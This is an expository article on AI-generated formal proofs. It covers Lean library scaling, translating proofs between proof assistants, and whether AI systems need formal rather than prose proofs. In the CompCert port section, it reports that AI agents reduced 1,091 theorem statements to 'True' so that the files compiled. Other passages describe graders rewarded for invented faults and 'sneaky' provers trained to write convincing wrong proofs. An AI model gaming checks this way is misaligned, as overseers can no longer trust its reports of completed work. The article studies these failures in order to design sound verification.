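The symbol `==` is a test that a program can run, while `=` expresses a mathematical statement. To convert one into the other, Lean needs a proof that the test is reliable for natural numbers, which it searches for automatically. Lean 4.35.0 found a proof that does not use the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any non-empty collection. Lean 4.36.0 found a different proof that does use it, so the listing grew from two axioms to three.

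The theorem means the same as before, and the change does not affect a receiver that allows all three standard axioms. But the website had listed certain theorems as not needing the axiom of choice, and under the new release eight of them appeared to need it. Two of the website's 26 files had also stopped compiling under newer releases. Only one of the 25 sets of instructions for repeating the checks specified a version of Lean. The others relied on whatever version the reader had, so they could fail under a newer one.

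Tau Ceti tries to keep such changes small by updating often. A program checks every hour for a recent version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever that version breaks before the update goes in. Other projects are supposed to depend only on tagged versions of Tau Ceti, which have passed a security audit. They can then choose when to update.

### Libraries of a billion lines

AI-written libraries are growing far beyond the size that Lean's tools were designed for. On 4 November the company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference on algebraic geometry. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, the Lean version has about 16 million lines, and each declaration links to the matching passage of the original. De Moura puts a project on a single result, the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, at more than 50 million lines.

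In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) calls for a formal library of all known mathematics and endorses Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project. The Stacks Project took over 2,000 lines per page. At that rate, a billion lines would cover fewer than half a million pages. Avigad and colleagues sympathise with the aim but object to calls to do it as fast as possible. They think a well-coordinated effort could greatly expand mathematical discovery, but a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

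Con-leche's run on the Riemann hypothesis proof gives a rough estimate for checking a billion lines. If everything grew in proportion to the number of lines, the check would need a 3.5-terabyte export, about three hours on the same 64 threads, and nearly 3 terabytes of memory. The time would be acceptable, but very few computers have that much memory.

The first of two changes de Moura wants is a binary export format. Lean's current exports are text files that repeat the same field labels on line after line and write every reference in digits. A binary file can leave out the labels and store the numbers compactly. Ordinary compression shrinks the Riemann hypothesis export to an eighth of its size, which suggests that much of it is repetition. A smaller file saves storage and reading time, but the checker still needs memory for the mathematics in the file.

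The second is incremental checking, in which an external checker examines only what has changed since its last run. One way is to give every theorem a fingerprint computed from its statement, its proof, and the statements and definitions it relies on. The checker then skips any theorem whose fingerprint it has already accepted. When an author replaces a proof but keeps the statement, only that theorem needs a new check.

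Changing a definition requires much more checking, since everything built on it gets a new fingerprint. Lean 4.35.0 rebuilt `Decidable`, the basic notion for statements that a program can settle, and much mathematics depends on it. Incremental checking would help most while a library grows and least when Lean itself changes. The record of accepted fingerprints would also become part of the trusted base. If someone found a bug in the checker, the whole library would need checking again.

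### How provers find lemmas and make new ones

A larger library helps a prover only if the prover can find the right result in it. The documentation index for Mathlib and the packages it depends on has 404,440 entries, according to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026). Each entry gives an item's name, kind, full formal statement and any description in ordinary language, but not its proof.

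*AIProver* (2026) shows how one system uses such information. The agent is instructed to search whenever it is unsure that a lemma exists under a particular name. It can use LeanSearch, which takes a description in ordinary language, or Loogle, which can look for a pattern in the formal statement. For example, searching Loogle for `?a + ?b = ?b + ?a` finds the lemma that the order of addition does not matter. The agent can also search the text of Mathlib's source files.

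The same instructions require the agent to use Mathlib's name for a notion when the definition matches. If the agent spells out the property instead, the system treats the result as a different statement, even if the two are equivalent. This rule makes reuse easier because a theorem that assumes `Continuous f` works directly with Mathlib's lemmas about continuous functions, while one that spells out the definition needs an extra step each time.

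Most reused material still comes from Mathlib. *TheoremGraph* (2026) mapped the citations in 25 Lean libraries and found that the smaller research libraries depend mostly on Mathlib and much less on their own results. This fits a worry that Rémy Degenne raised in the sloplib debate. AI provers do well with Mathlib's carefully designed definitions, and he wondered how much of that ability would remain if another AI had written the definitions and their lemmas. Srinivas had seen one discouraging case, in which GPT-5.2 easily formalized the first definitions of a theorem about distributed computing but began adding unreasonable assumptions to its own lemmas as it moved further from Mathlib's material. The experiment was informal, took under three hours, and used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

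Developers have begun to build the cleaning agents that Kontorovich described. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an agent called the simplifier rewrites finished proofs to follow Mathlib's conventions. It renames lemmas, makes results more general and looks for single library theorems that can replace longer arguments, all without changing what any statement means. A more general lemma is a new statement, however, so the agent has to add it alongside the old one or show that the old one follows from it.

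Lean Pool has tested whether such extraction is worthwhile in one large case. Ilin reports that a rewrite of the Navier–Stokes and Euler project, which has over 600,000 lines, added reusable results for later proofs. The project then took about 1% longer to compile (888 seconds instead of 880), but a later piece of code that used the new results compiled with less computation and memory than before. The comparison measured the resources needed to compile an existing proof, so it does not show whether the extracted lemmas would help a prover find a proof it would otherwise have missed.

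## Moving proofs between proof assistants

Tau Ceti, Lean Pool and the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis are all in Lean, but much other formal work is not. The proofs about seL4, the core of a secure operating system, are in Isabelle, and those about the C compiler CompCert are in Rocq. To build on all of this work, AI systems could settle on one proof assistant and move everything there, or agree on a format that several assistants read and write.

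Translating proofs directly between every pair of ten proof assistants takes 90 one-way translators. With a common format, it takes only 20, because each assistant needs one translator to the format and one from it. Either way, the translators have to handle differences in logic, equality and definitions.

### Different foundations

Set theory has one kind of object, the set, and one basic relation, membership. Mathematicians build everything else from these. The usual construction makes 3 the set {0, 1, 2}, so "2 is a member of 3" is a true statement. Lean rejects this statement with a type error, because numbers in Lean are not objects that can have members.

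Higher-order logic gives every object a type and takes functions as basic. HOL Light starts with two types, one for propositions and one for infinitely many unspecified individuals. It defines the rest using equality and a choice operator, which picks an object with a given property if there is one. A type cannot depend on a number, so HOL Light has no direct way to express "a list of n real numbers" for a variable n. It uses a type with n members in place of n.

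Dependent type theory, the foundation of Lean and Rocq, removes that restriction. It also lets functions take proofs as arguments and arranges types in levels.

Moving from a simpler logic to a richer one is fairly straightforward. Blanqui and Gontard (2026), in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*, translate HOL Light's logic into Rocq with three added axioms. Under these axioms, two functions are equal if they always give the same output for the same input, two propositions are equal if each implies the other, and one can pick an object that fits a description whenever such an object exists. Mario Carneiro has also converted HOL Light proofs into Metamath's set theory.

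The opposite direction is much harder. According to Blanqui and Gontard, nobody knows how to eliminate dependent types and type levels in general, although it can be done in some cases. One can model Lean's types as sets, as con-leche's correctness proof does, but a theorem translated that way would be about the sets in the model, not the receiving library's own numbers.

Lean and Rocq belong to the same family of proof assistants, but some Rocq definitions cannot be carried over to Lean directly. In Rocq, but not in Lean, a type at one level also belongs to every higher level. The Rocq version of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, uses this to state all its quantifiers at one fixed level. *Iris in Lean* (2026) explains that the Lean version had to use a construction based on sets instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, encountered another difference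 when they had AI agents port CompCert to Lean. CompCert describes a program that runs forever by an infinite sequence of events, which Rocq can define directly as data. Lean 4.33 could not do this, so the agents used a function that gives the event at each position.

### Steps that one kernel computes silently

Lean's kernel can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by a calculation that the proof does not record. HOL Light's kernel requires an explicit inference for almost every step, even for replacing f(3) with 3 + 1 when f is the function that adds 1. A translator from HOL Light to Rocq can keep these steps, though the resulting files are enormous. Rocq's kernel, like Lean's, performs calculations by itself, so a translator going the other way has to find each one and write it out.

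Lean also applies its rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal without an explicit step in the proof. Suppose `root x h` is the square root of x, where h is a proof that x is not negative. If `h₁` and `h₂` are both proofs that 5 is not negative, Lean will accept a theorem about `root 5 h₁` where it expects one about `root 5 h₂`. In a system without this rule, the translator must prove that the two expressions are equal and then insert a cast, which carries an object from one type to another given a proof that the types are equal. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026) uses Vaishnav's tool Lean4Less, which inserts such casts into Lean proofs automatically.

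### One concept, several definitions

HOL Light constructs the real numbers from functions on the natural numbers that are nearly additive. One such function f for √2 multiplies n by √2 and rounds down, which gives 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 for n from 1 to 5. The ratio f(n)/n approaches √2 as n grows. Two functions represent the same number if their difference stays within a fixed bound. Mathlib instead uses sequences of fractions whose terms get arbitrarily close to each other, and Rocq has several constructions of its own.

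All complete ordered fields have the same structure, so once someone has proved that two versions of the real numbers are complete ordered fields, theorems can pass from one to the other.

Subtraction is more troublesome. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. In PVS, a proof assistant used mainly for verifying hardware and software, the natural numbers are part of the integers, so 3 − 5 = −2. The statement (n − m) + m = n is therefore true for all natural numbers in PVS but fails in Lean for n = 3 and m = 5, because the left side is 5. Since the two subtractions give different answers, they can't be proved equal, and the translator has to add the condition that m is at most n or restate the theorem for Lean's integers.

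Division by zero raises the same problem. Lean sets x/0 to 0 so that every division has a value. In the B method, which uses set theory to develop software, some operators have no value for certain inputs. *BARReL* (2026), which turns the B method's proof obligations into Lean theorems, adds explicit conditions for those operators, such as requiring a nonzero divisor for division. Without that condition, a Lean theorem could hold for a zero divisor only because Lean sets x/0 to 0.

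### Moving one theorem from HOL Light to Rocq

The theorem m + n = n + m shows which parts of a translation are mechanical. HOL Light defines its natural numbers, `num`, as a copy of part of its type of individuals. It defines addition, `ADD`, by using the choice operator to pick a function that satisfies two equations:

```
ADD 0 n = n
ADD (SUC m) n = SUC (ADD m n)
```

`SUC` gives the next number. Two programs do the mechanical work. Hol2dk extracts the definitions and proofs from HOL Light and writes them in an intermediate language called Dedukti, and Lambdapi turns the result into Rocq:

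```
forall m n : num, ADD m n = ADD n m
```

Rocq accepts the translated proof, but Rocq's users would have little use for the theorem because it is stated in terms of `num` and `ADD`. They work with the type `nat` and the function `add`, and their libraries contain nothing about `num` and `ADD`.

Someone therefore has to align the two versions, which means choosing a counterpart for each notion and proving that it fits. For the type, this requires functions that convert between `nat` and HOL Light's individuals, and proofs that they pair the numbers with the right individuals one to one. For addition, it requires a proof that `add` equals `ADD`, which has two parts. Rocq's `add` satisfies both equations above, and, by induction on the first argument, no other function does. Blanqui and Gontard wrote a tactic that proves both parts:

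```
Lemma ADD_def : add = ADD. Proof. by total_align. Qed.
```

A short file then lists the replacements, with lines such as `builtin "nat" := num`. When Lambdapi runs again, it produces the theorem that a Rocq user would expect:

```
forall m n : nat, add m n = add n m
```

The proof survives the replacement because HOL Light's theorems about addition rely only on its defining property, which `add` shares.

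In this way Blanqui and Gontard moved more than 20,000 theorems of logic, analysis and topology with about 8,000 lines of alignments. Their tactic worked for 71 of the 72 recursive functions they aligned. Many of the theorems were already in Rocq, but others were new, such as the ratio test for whether an infinite series converges.

The translated ratio test still expresses the dimension of a space as a type, so a Rocq user has to apply another lemma to get an ordinary number. The alignment also needed extra lemmas relating two measures of a vector's size, because HOL Light uses Euclidean length and the Rocq library for analysis uses the largest coordinate.

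The translated proofs are also very large. The analysis library became 91 GB of Rocq files, which took 21 hours to check on a computer with 32 threads, while HOL Light checked and recorded the originals in two and a half hours. Aligning the theorems with the more advanced Rocq library raises the checking time to several days. The published package contains only definitions and statements, with a script that regenerates the proofs, so a user who doesn't run the script is trusting the translators.

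### From the QED manifesto to Dedukti

The hope for a shared store of formal mathematics is much older than these tools. In 1994 an anonymous group of researchers published the QED manifesto, which called for a computer system that would hold all important mathematical knowledge, formally checked. The system would support different logics by encoding them in a simple "root logic" that everyone could accept. Two workshops followed, and then the project faded. In 2007 the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk blamed this on how few people worked on formalization and how little formal proofs looked like ordinary mathematics. AI has largely removed the first obstacle, and the second matters less when machines read the proofs.

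OpenTheory, which Joe Hurd developed from the late 2000s, had the narrower aim of moving proofs between HOL Light and its close relatives HOL4 and ProofPower, whose logics are nearly the same. An OpenTheory file is a list of commands that build types, expressions and theorems one inference at a time. Files come in packages, and each package states what it assumes and what it proves. A receiving system can supply its own definition of addition if that definition satisfies the assumed equations, so the format supports alignments. Its standard library covered basics such as logic, natural numbers, lists and sets, but the format stayed within the HOL family.

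Dedukti, the intermediate language in the example above, is meant for many families. It is a logical framework, a language for describing other logics, and it has very few rules of its own. Users declare the symbols of a logic and add rewrite rules, which tell Dedukti to treat one expression as another. A simple logic could begin like this:

```
Prop : Type
imp  : Prop → Prop → Prop
Prf  : Prop → Type

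Prf (imp a b)  ↪  Prf a → Prf b
```

The first three lines introduce propositions, implication, and a type of proofs for each proposition. The last line is the rewrite rule, which makes a proof of "a implies b" the same thing as a function that turns proofs of a into proofs of b. The function that returns its input is then a proof of "a implies a", and Dedukti can confirm this by ordinary type checking. A similar rule handles "for all".

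Rewrite rules also let Dedukti do calculations that are not written out in the proof. With the rules `add 0 y ↪ y` and `add (s x) y ↪ s (add x y)`, where `s` means "the next number", it treats 1 + 1 and 2 as the same expression and needs no proof that they are equal.

Logics that have a feature in common can use the same symbols and rules for it. A proof that uses only shared features can move to any logic that has those features. Logipedia, an online library of Dedukti proofs, used this idea to let users download proofs for several proof assistants. Its best-known content was a development of arithmetic from the proof assistant Matita, leading up to Fermat's little theorem. François Thiré first rewrote this development to avoid the features of Matita's logic that simpler systems lack, and then exported it to systems including Rocq, Lean, PVS and the HOL family.

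Dedukti has since been used to translate 20,000 theorems from HOL Light, but translation from Lean is at a much earlier stage. Blanqui and Vaishnav first run Lean4Less to remove the implicit equalities that rewrite rules cannot express, then translate the result. They prove that a correct Lean proof becomes a correct Dedukti proof, assuming two properties of Lean's type theory that researchers are still trying to prove in full. Their prototype, lean2dk, works on test files and small libraries but does not yet properly handle Lean's built-in arithmetic for large numbers.

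A finished translator from Lean would not supply the alignments. Blanqui and Gontard proved theirs in Rocq, and someone would have to prove them again for each new receiving system. A common format reduces the number of translators needed much more than it reduces this work.

### Between Lean and Rocq

Gaëtan Gilbert built a direct importer that lets Rocq read Lean's export files without the intermediate language. The post *Alpha Announcement* describes the importer's first version, from the time of Lean 3. The importer turns Lean's propositions into a special kind of Rocq proposition whose proofs all count as equal. Some Lean definitions apply both to propositions and to ordinary types, which Rocq does not allow, so the importer makes separate copies as needed.

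Early results show that transferring proofs can fail even between systems as closely related as Lean and Rocq. Rocq got stuck on facts as simple as 0 < 2 in an ordered field because it compared proofs piece by piece before checking whether they proved the same proposition, which would be enough to make them equal. Gilbert fixed that, but a few other entries still failed. After he also copied Lean's rule for choosing which definitions to unfold first, all of Lean's standard library passed in 284 seconds, compared with 8 seconds in Lean's own checker. In an earlier run on Mathlib, with equality checks switched off and a ten-second limit per entry, the importer skipped 11,867 of 66,400 entries.

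The Lean-to-Rocq importer is now a plugin, which Rocq's package index lists as version 0.0.1 for Rocq 9.1. To move proofs from Rocq to Lean, people have mostly rewritten the source by hand or with AI.

The CompCert port is the largest example. One expert directed parallel AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and later GPT-6 Astra. In about six weeks, the agents turned roughly 149,000 lines of Rocq into 392,000 lines of Lean and proved all 4,908 theorems and other obligations on the project's list. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The recorded sessions used 83.5 billion tokens, nearly all of them text that the agents read.

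### Translation by language models

A language model can translate either the script or the proof term. Terms are often more alike across proof assistants than scripts are. In Rocq, the term for `swap` has the same structure as in Lean, with `conj` in place of `And.intro`, but the tactics have different names and behave differently.

In *Babel-formal*, Stoskopf, Cohen and Tabareau used the proof term as a pivot between Lean and Rocq. They trained a model to turn proof terms into scripts, using pairs of terms and scripts from the same proof assistant, so they did not need a collection of proofs that exist in both. The surrounding definitions still have to match when the model translates a proof, or the term would refer to things that the receiving proof assistant lacks.

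They tested this on 14 files with 117 lemmas, and also had GPT-5 translate the scripts directly, with four rounds of error messages. LLM4Rocq's *Babel-Formal*, the project's code page, gives these success rates:

| Method | Lean to Rocq | Rocq to Lean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, from the script | 82.9% | 67.5% |
| Trained model, from the proof term, up to 128 attempts | 68.3% | 40.2% |
| At least one of the two | 89.7% | 83.7% |

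The general model did better alone, but the trained model solved many lemmas that the general one missed, especially when moving proofs from Rocq to Lean. Some of the gain from using both may come simply from making more attempts.

*ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) introduces a larger test that covers Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. It has 1,560 files with 6,848 theorems, and every item exists in all four systems. One group of files is self-contained, with its own definitions and axioms. The others come from real libraries and competition problems. Each of five models had one attempt at each translation and received no error messages.

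The best model, GPT-5.5, translated 29.1% of the files when it only had to produce statements that the receiving system would accept, and 10.5% when it had to produce complete proofs. For proofs, it succeeded on 29.7% of the self-contained files and 5.2% of those from real libraries. Whether the two systems had the same kind of logic made little difference, and the success rate for proofs across all five models was between 2.2% and 4.5% in either case. A model that can write Rocq's logic still fails if it uses the wrong name for a lemma in Rocq's library or relies on a lemma the library doesn't have.

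These rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do with tools and time. The CompCert agents could run Lean, read the errors and try again, and they finished every proof. Feedback helped weaker models too. In *Minif2f in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues translated 478 of 488 competition statements into Rocq by showing models their errors over several rounds.

### What the receiving kernel can check

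A proof translator can be unreliable, because the receiving proof assistant's kernel rejects invalid proofs. If a translated proof differs from the original but the kernel accepts it, the theorem is still proved.

Statements have no such protection, because the receiving kernel has no access to the original. In the CompCert port, the first review found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which always holds. The files had compiled without errors. Wu and colleagues tested 322 translated statements that Lean had accepted by trying to prove each equivalent to a reference version with a limited set of tactics. They succeeded for 54%, though some of the rest may be faithful translations that the tactics could not handle. Experts who read 150 of the Rocq statements from Viennot and colleagues found only three errors.

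Wang and colleagues reviewed the statements before most of the proof work began, so that agents would not spend weeks on the wrong theorems. A few mistakes got through. One theorem, about when a number fits within a computer's number format, had lost two assumptions about the format, and agents discovered this by constructing a counterexample that Lean could check. The researchers also tested the two compilers on 18,807 programs at the higher optimisation level and found identical intermediate code for all of them. For the final guarantee, a reader only needs to check that the theorem matches CompCert's and that both versions describe C and the machine's assembly language in the same way, without comparing every internal definition.

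A kernel can compare two statements once both are in its own language. The company Theorem did this for *Logical Foundations*, a widely used Rocq textbook. *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean* (Gross, 2026) describes how AI systems translated the book's 1,276 statements into Lean and Gilbert's importer brought the translations back into Rocq. The AI then had to prove in Rocq that each translation matched the original, and it did so for 97% of the statements. The other 39 depended on six difficult ones, which took people about two days, according to Theorem's *lf-lean*. A program generates the required theorem from the Rocq source, so nobody has to judge each translation separately.

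This check takes a lot of code. About 60,000 lines of Lean came with about 720,000 lines of Rocq to show that the Lean was right. Gross also warns that the check is strict and pushes models to copy the structure of the original, even where a Lean author would write something else. Blanqui and Gontard follow the same principle in their alignments, bringing both functions into Rocq and proving `add = ADD` there.

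### Settling on Lean or keeping several systems

The argument for Lean is mainly about network effects. Each new theorem in Mathlib makes Lean more useful for the next project, and each new project gives AI companies more Lean code to train on. Teaching materials are moving to Lean too. *Software Foundations in Lean*, an ongoing rewrite of the textbook series that includes *Logical Foundations*, has two completed volumes.

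Wang and colleagues tested whether the move also helps AI agents. They gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours with each version of CompCert to make the compiled programs faster while keeping the correctness proof. On 29 small programs, code from the resulting Lean version took 11.7% less time to run than the original compiler's code, compared with 2.3% less for the Rocq version. The agent completed 106 working variants in Lean and 40 in Rocq. But there was only one run in each system, and the two compilers did not start out equal, so the result is suggestive at best.

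*Hidden Theorems*, a blog post about proofs that AI companies overlook, counted about 251,000 files with Lean proofs on the code-sharing site GitHub and about 624,000 with proofs in other systems. The counts are rough and seem to predate the giant AI-written releases. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone could raise the figure for Lean by as much as 70%. The older systems may keep an advantage in variety, because their proofs cover compilers, operating systems and processors that Lean's mathematical libraries hardly touch. This variety of training data is as much a reason to translate those proofs into Lean as to keep using the other systems.

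The best reason to keep several proof assistants is that their errors are more independent. Several checkers for Lean can expose a bug in one of them, but they all implement the same logic and read the same definitions. A second proof assistant with a different foundation would also guard against a flaw in Lean's logic. *Lean4Lean* reports that repeated soundness bugs in Rocq were one motive for giving Lean a simpler kernel, a lesson its designers could not have learned if there had been only one system. The protection is weaker for translated statements, because a faithful translation preserves a wrong definition. To catch such a mistake, someone has to formalize the theorem again from the informal source.

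The other reason is existing verified software. Besides seL4 and CompCert, *Hidden Theorems* lists PVS proofs about avoiding aircraft collisions and proofs about the Java virtual machine in ACL2, a system whose logic is close to the programming language Lisp. People maintain these proofs along with the software, so a port would have to keep up with every change or replace the original.

Lean is the sensible default for AI systems that exchange new mathematics. Most of the recent material is already in Lean, and a common library removes the alignment work that caused the most trouble in every transfer described above. Choosing Lean is also less binding than it would have been a few years ago, because agents have shown that they can move a large development between proof assistants in weeks. However, Lean's users cannot yet check their proofs independently in another logic at scale. Only the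 translation from HOL Light to Rocq has carried tens of thousands of theorems between different foundations, and translators from Lean still struggle with libraries far smaller than the proofs that most need independent checking.

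## Whether AI systems need a formal language to exchange proofs

Choosing Lean, or a format that several proof assistants share, makes sense only if AI systems need a formal language. They may not need one, because mathematicians exchange proofs in prose, and language models read and write prose well.

The usual argument for a formal language starts from the fact that AI systems make mistakes in proofs. A system that receives a proof therefore has to check it. Only a formal proof can be checked without judgement, so the systems must exchange formal proofs.

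The first two steps are sound. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them, and none of the three had Lean code. Senders also overrate their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate model easily found mistakes.

The third step has exceptions. To show that a number is not prime, a sender can give two factors, and the receiver only has to multiply them. But *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which describes a benchmark of open problems, points out that most open problems require a general proof and have no such object to check, so the benchmark requires formal proofs.

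The conclusion goes too far. It assumes that judgement is not reliable enough, although people have used it to check nearly all of mathematics. It also extends a claim about proofs to everything the systems might send each other.

### When another model grades the prose

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the company DeepSeek, shows how a language model can learn to judge prose proofs. Human experts gave sample proofs a score of 1 if they were complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. A model then graded the same proofs and listed their faults. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the experts' score.

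The grader could still earn this reward if it gave a bad proof the right score but reported faults that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its assessment in the grader's reward. They then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. They also rewarded this model for reporting its own mistakes.

On hard problems, the finished system revises its proofs until one passes 64 separate gradings or the system runs out of rounds. Human experts confirmed that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

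Repeated grading only helps with the kinds of mistakes that the grader sometimes catches. If each grading had an independent 10% chance of catching a mistake, all 64 would miss it about once in 850 cases.

Graders have done worse on research mathematics. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) took lemmas from new papers and had models prove them and grade their own proofs. In September 2025, human experts read 44 of the accepted proofs and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on the model. In a later round, with lemmas from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 accepted 83 of its own 120 proofs, while GPT-5.5 accepted 37 of Gemini's proofs. Experts had not yet reviewed that round, but the two graders disagreed on at least 46 proofs, so in each of those cases one grader was wrong or the two applied different standards.

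Human graders also disagree. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 olympiad solutions and had two experts grade each solution from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and differed by at most one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

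A model's verdict can also change when someone questions it. In an experiment from *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), two models assessed whether Lean statements matched their informal originals, and both called the same 17 statements faithful. When the researchers replied that the original problem seemed to have one answer but Lean had accepted two, both models reversed all 17 verdicts. The reply contained relevant evidence, so the new verdicts may well be right, which would mean that both models' original verdicts were wrong.

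According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best inexpensive models did as well as frontier models at pass-or-fail grading of proofs, for 1–10% of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote made an accepted proof more likely to be correct. *Theoria* (2026) describes a stricter method that certifies informal reasoning step by step. This method certified 105 of 185 answers, and 96 of those matched the reference answer under strict grading.

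Such error rates may be acceptable for a single result, but errors accumulate in a library. Suppose 99% of accepted lemmas are correct and a proof depends on 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is only about 37%. At the same rate, a library the size of Mathlib would contain nearly 3,000 incorrect theorems. A kernel can have bugs, but it does not routinely accept a small share of ordinary mistakes.

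### Training a prover to be easy to check

A sender could make prose more reliable by writing it so that even a weak reader can spot a mistake. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used a game to train models to write this way. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the rounds repeated.

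Ideally, the verifier is both complete, meaning it accepts every correct solution the helpful prover writes, and sound, meaning it rejects every incorrect solution, whoever wrote it. A kernel is meant to be sound by design because it follows the rules of a logic, whereas the verifier in the game only approaches soundness as it trains against the tricks the sneaky prover has found so far.

As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method makes honest solutions clearer but also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong ones.

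Training the model to write clearly also reduced its accuracy. On grade-school problems, the model trained in the game got about 60% right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator's answers were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a prover trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test the rewritten solutions on people. They also note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of its poor result.

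Both games score a solution by comparing its final answer with one the researchers already know, so a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number counts as correct. A proof of an open conjecture has no known answer to compare with, so this training would need another way to tell good proofs from bad ones. Lean can do that if the translator writes a formal proof.

### From prose to Lean and back

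Many AI systems already divide the work this way. One case from January 2026 is Erdős Problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof and Harmonic's prover Aristotle formalized it in Lean. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean proof back into prose for a wider audience (*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, 2026).

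Sothanaphan calls one problem the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously, with no earlier solution found in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it. The website that collects Erdős problems had stated this one vaguely, and it was unclear what Erdős had meant. Lean could check a proof for any one interpretation but couldn't show which one he intended.

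*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a pipeline that uses two copies of GPT-5. One copy, the prover, proposes a proof in prose, and the other, the verifier, accepts it or reports where and why it fails. After the verifier accepts a proof, the prover writes a Lean version. A person then compares the assumptions and conclusion of the Lean version with those of the original theorem, and Lean checks the proof.

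Le Duc and Liberti stress that this procedure certifies only the Lean proof, not the prose. In November 2025 they warned readers not to treat any of their results as correct yet, because formalization was taking much longer than expected.

Some systems work entirely in prose. Google DeepMind's Aletheia writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, and it solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. Experts still have to read such proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes another benchmark of prose proofs, for which thirty experts reviewed just 39 submissions. A model grader can help by choosing which drafts are worth sending to an expert or formalizing.

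### Exchanging vectors instead of words

Language models can also communicate without text. As a model reads, it computes vectors (long lists of numbers) for each piece of text and keeps some of them in a memory called the key–value cache, which it uses to write each new word. A model that receives a text normally has to compute its own cache for it. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a method in which the receiving model instead joins the sender's cache to its own and continues from there.

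The clearest gain is speed. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that the receiver began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than when the models exchanged text. Some papers also report better accuracy. In LatentMAS, copies of one model pass their caches along a chain. The LatentMAS paper reports an average accuracy gain of 2.8% over a text version on nine benchmarks.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the caches' content explains that gain by giving the receiver a cache from a different problem. On standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, this swap changed the main model family's accuracy by less than 2.8 points. In one medical test, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using another problem's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver apparently needed a well-formed cache but made little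 use of what the sender had worked out.

The result differed when the receiver needed information that only the sender had. In one task, the sender saw how four invented names were paired with code words, and the receiver had to pick the right match. One model scored 100% with the right cache and about 25% with a cache that lacked the answer. Caches can therefore carry information, though a better benchmark score does not show that they did.

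In the same task, about 64% of the receiver's answers followed the cache from the wrong problem. Failing to detect this mismatch is a serious weakness if the content is supposed to be a proof. *KVMARK* (2026) addresses the related danger that someone may alter a cache on its way to the receiver.

Copies of one model can share caches directly, but different models generally need a learned conversion between their vectors, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026). Earlier methods trained a separate converter for each pair of models, just as direct translation between proof assistants needs a translator for each pair. The method in *Think Before You Speak* needs no such training and works between models of different sizes and abilities. Transfer is still uneven. In their test with private information, Cheng and colleagues found partial transfer in a system called KVComm and no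 detectable transfer in C2C, which converts caches between different models.

Even a perfectly transferred cache would not be a proof. A formal proof means the same to every correct checker, while a cache's meaning depends on the model using it and may change with a new version of that model. A cache might make the receiver confident that the theorem is true, but a sender could train a cache to produce that confidence without a valid argument.

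The problem with a model's vectors is that they lack a reliable public checking procedure. A succinct proof is also unreadable to people, but it has such a procedure. If someone defined one for the vectors, they would become a formal proof in an unusual notation. Until then, the receiver can treat a cache of vectors as a hint, use it to write a Lean proof, and have the Lean kernel check that proof.

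### Formal languages designed for language models

AI systems do not have to use a formal language that people designed for themselves. *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language* (2026) notes that researchers have paid relatively little attention to which formal languages suit language models.

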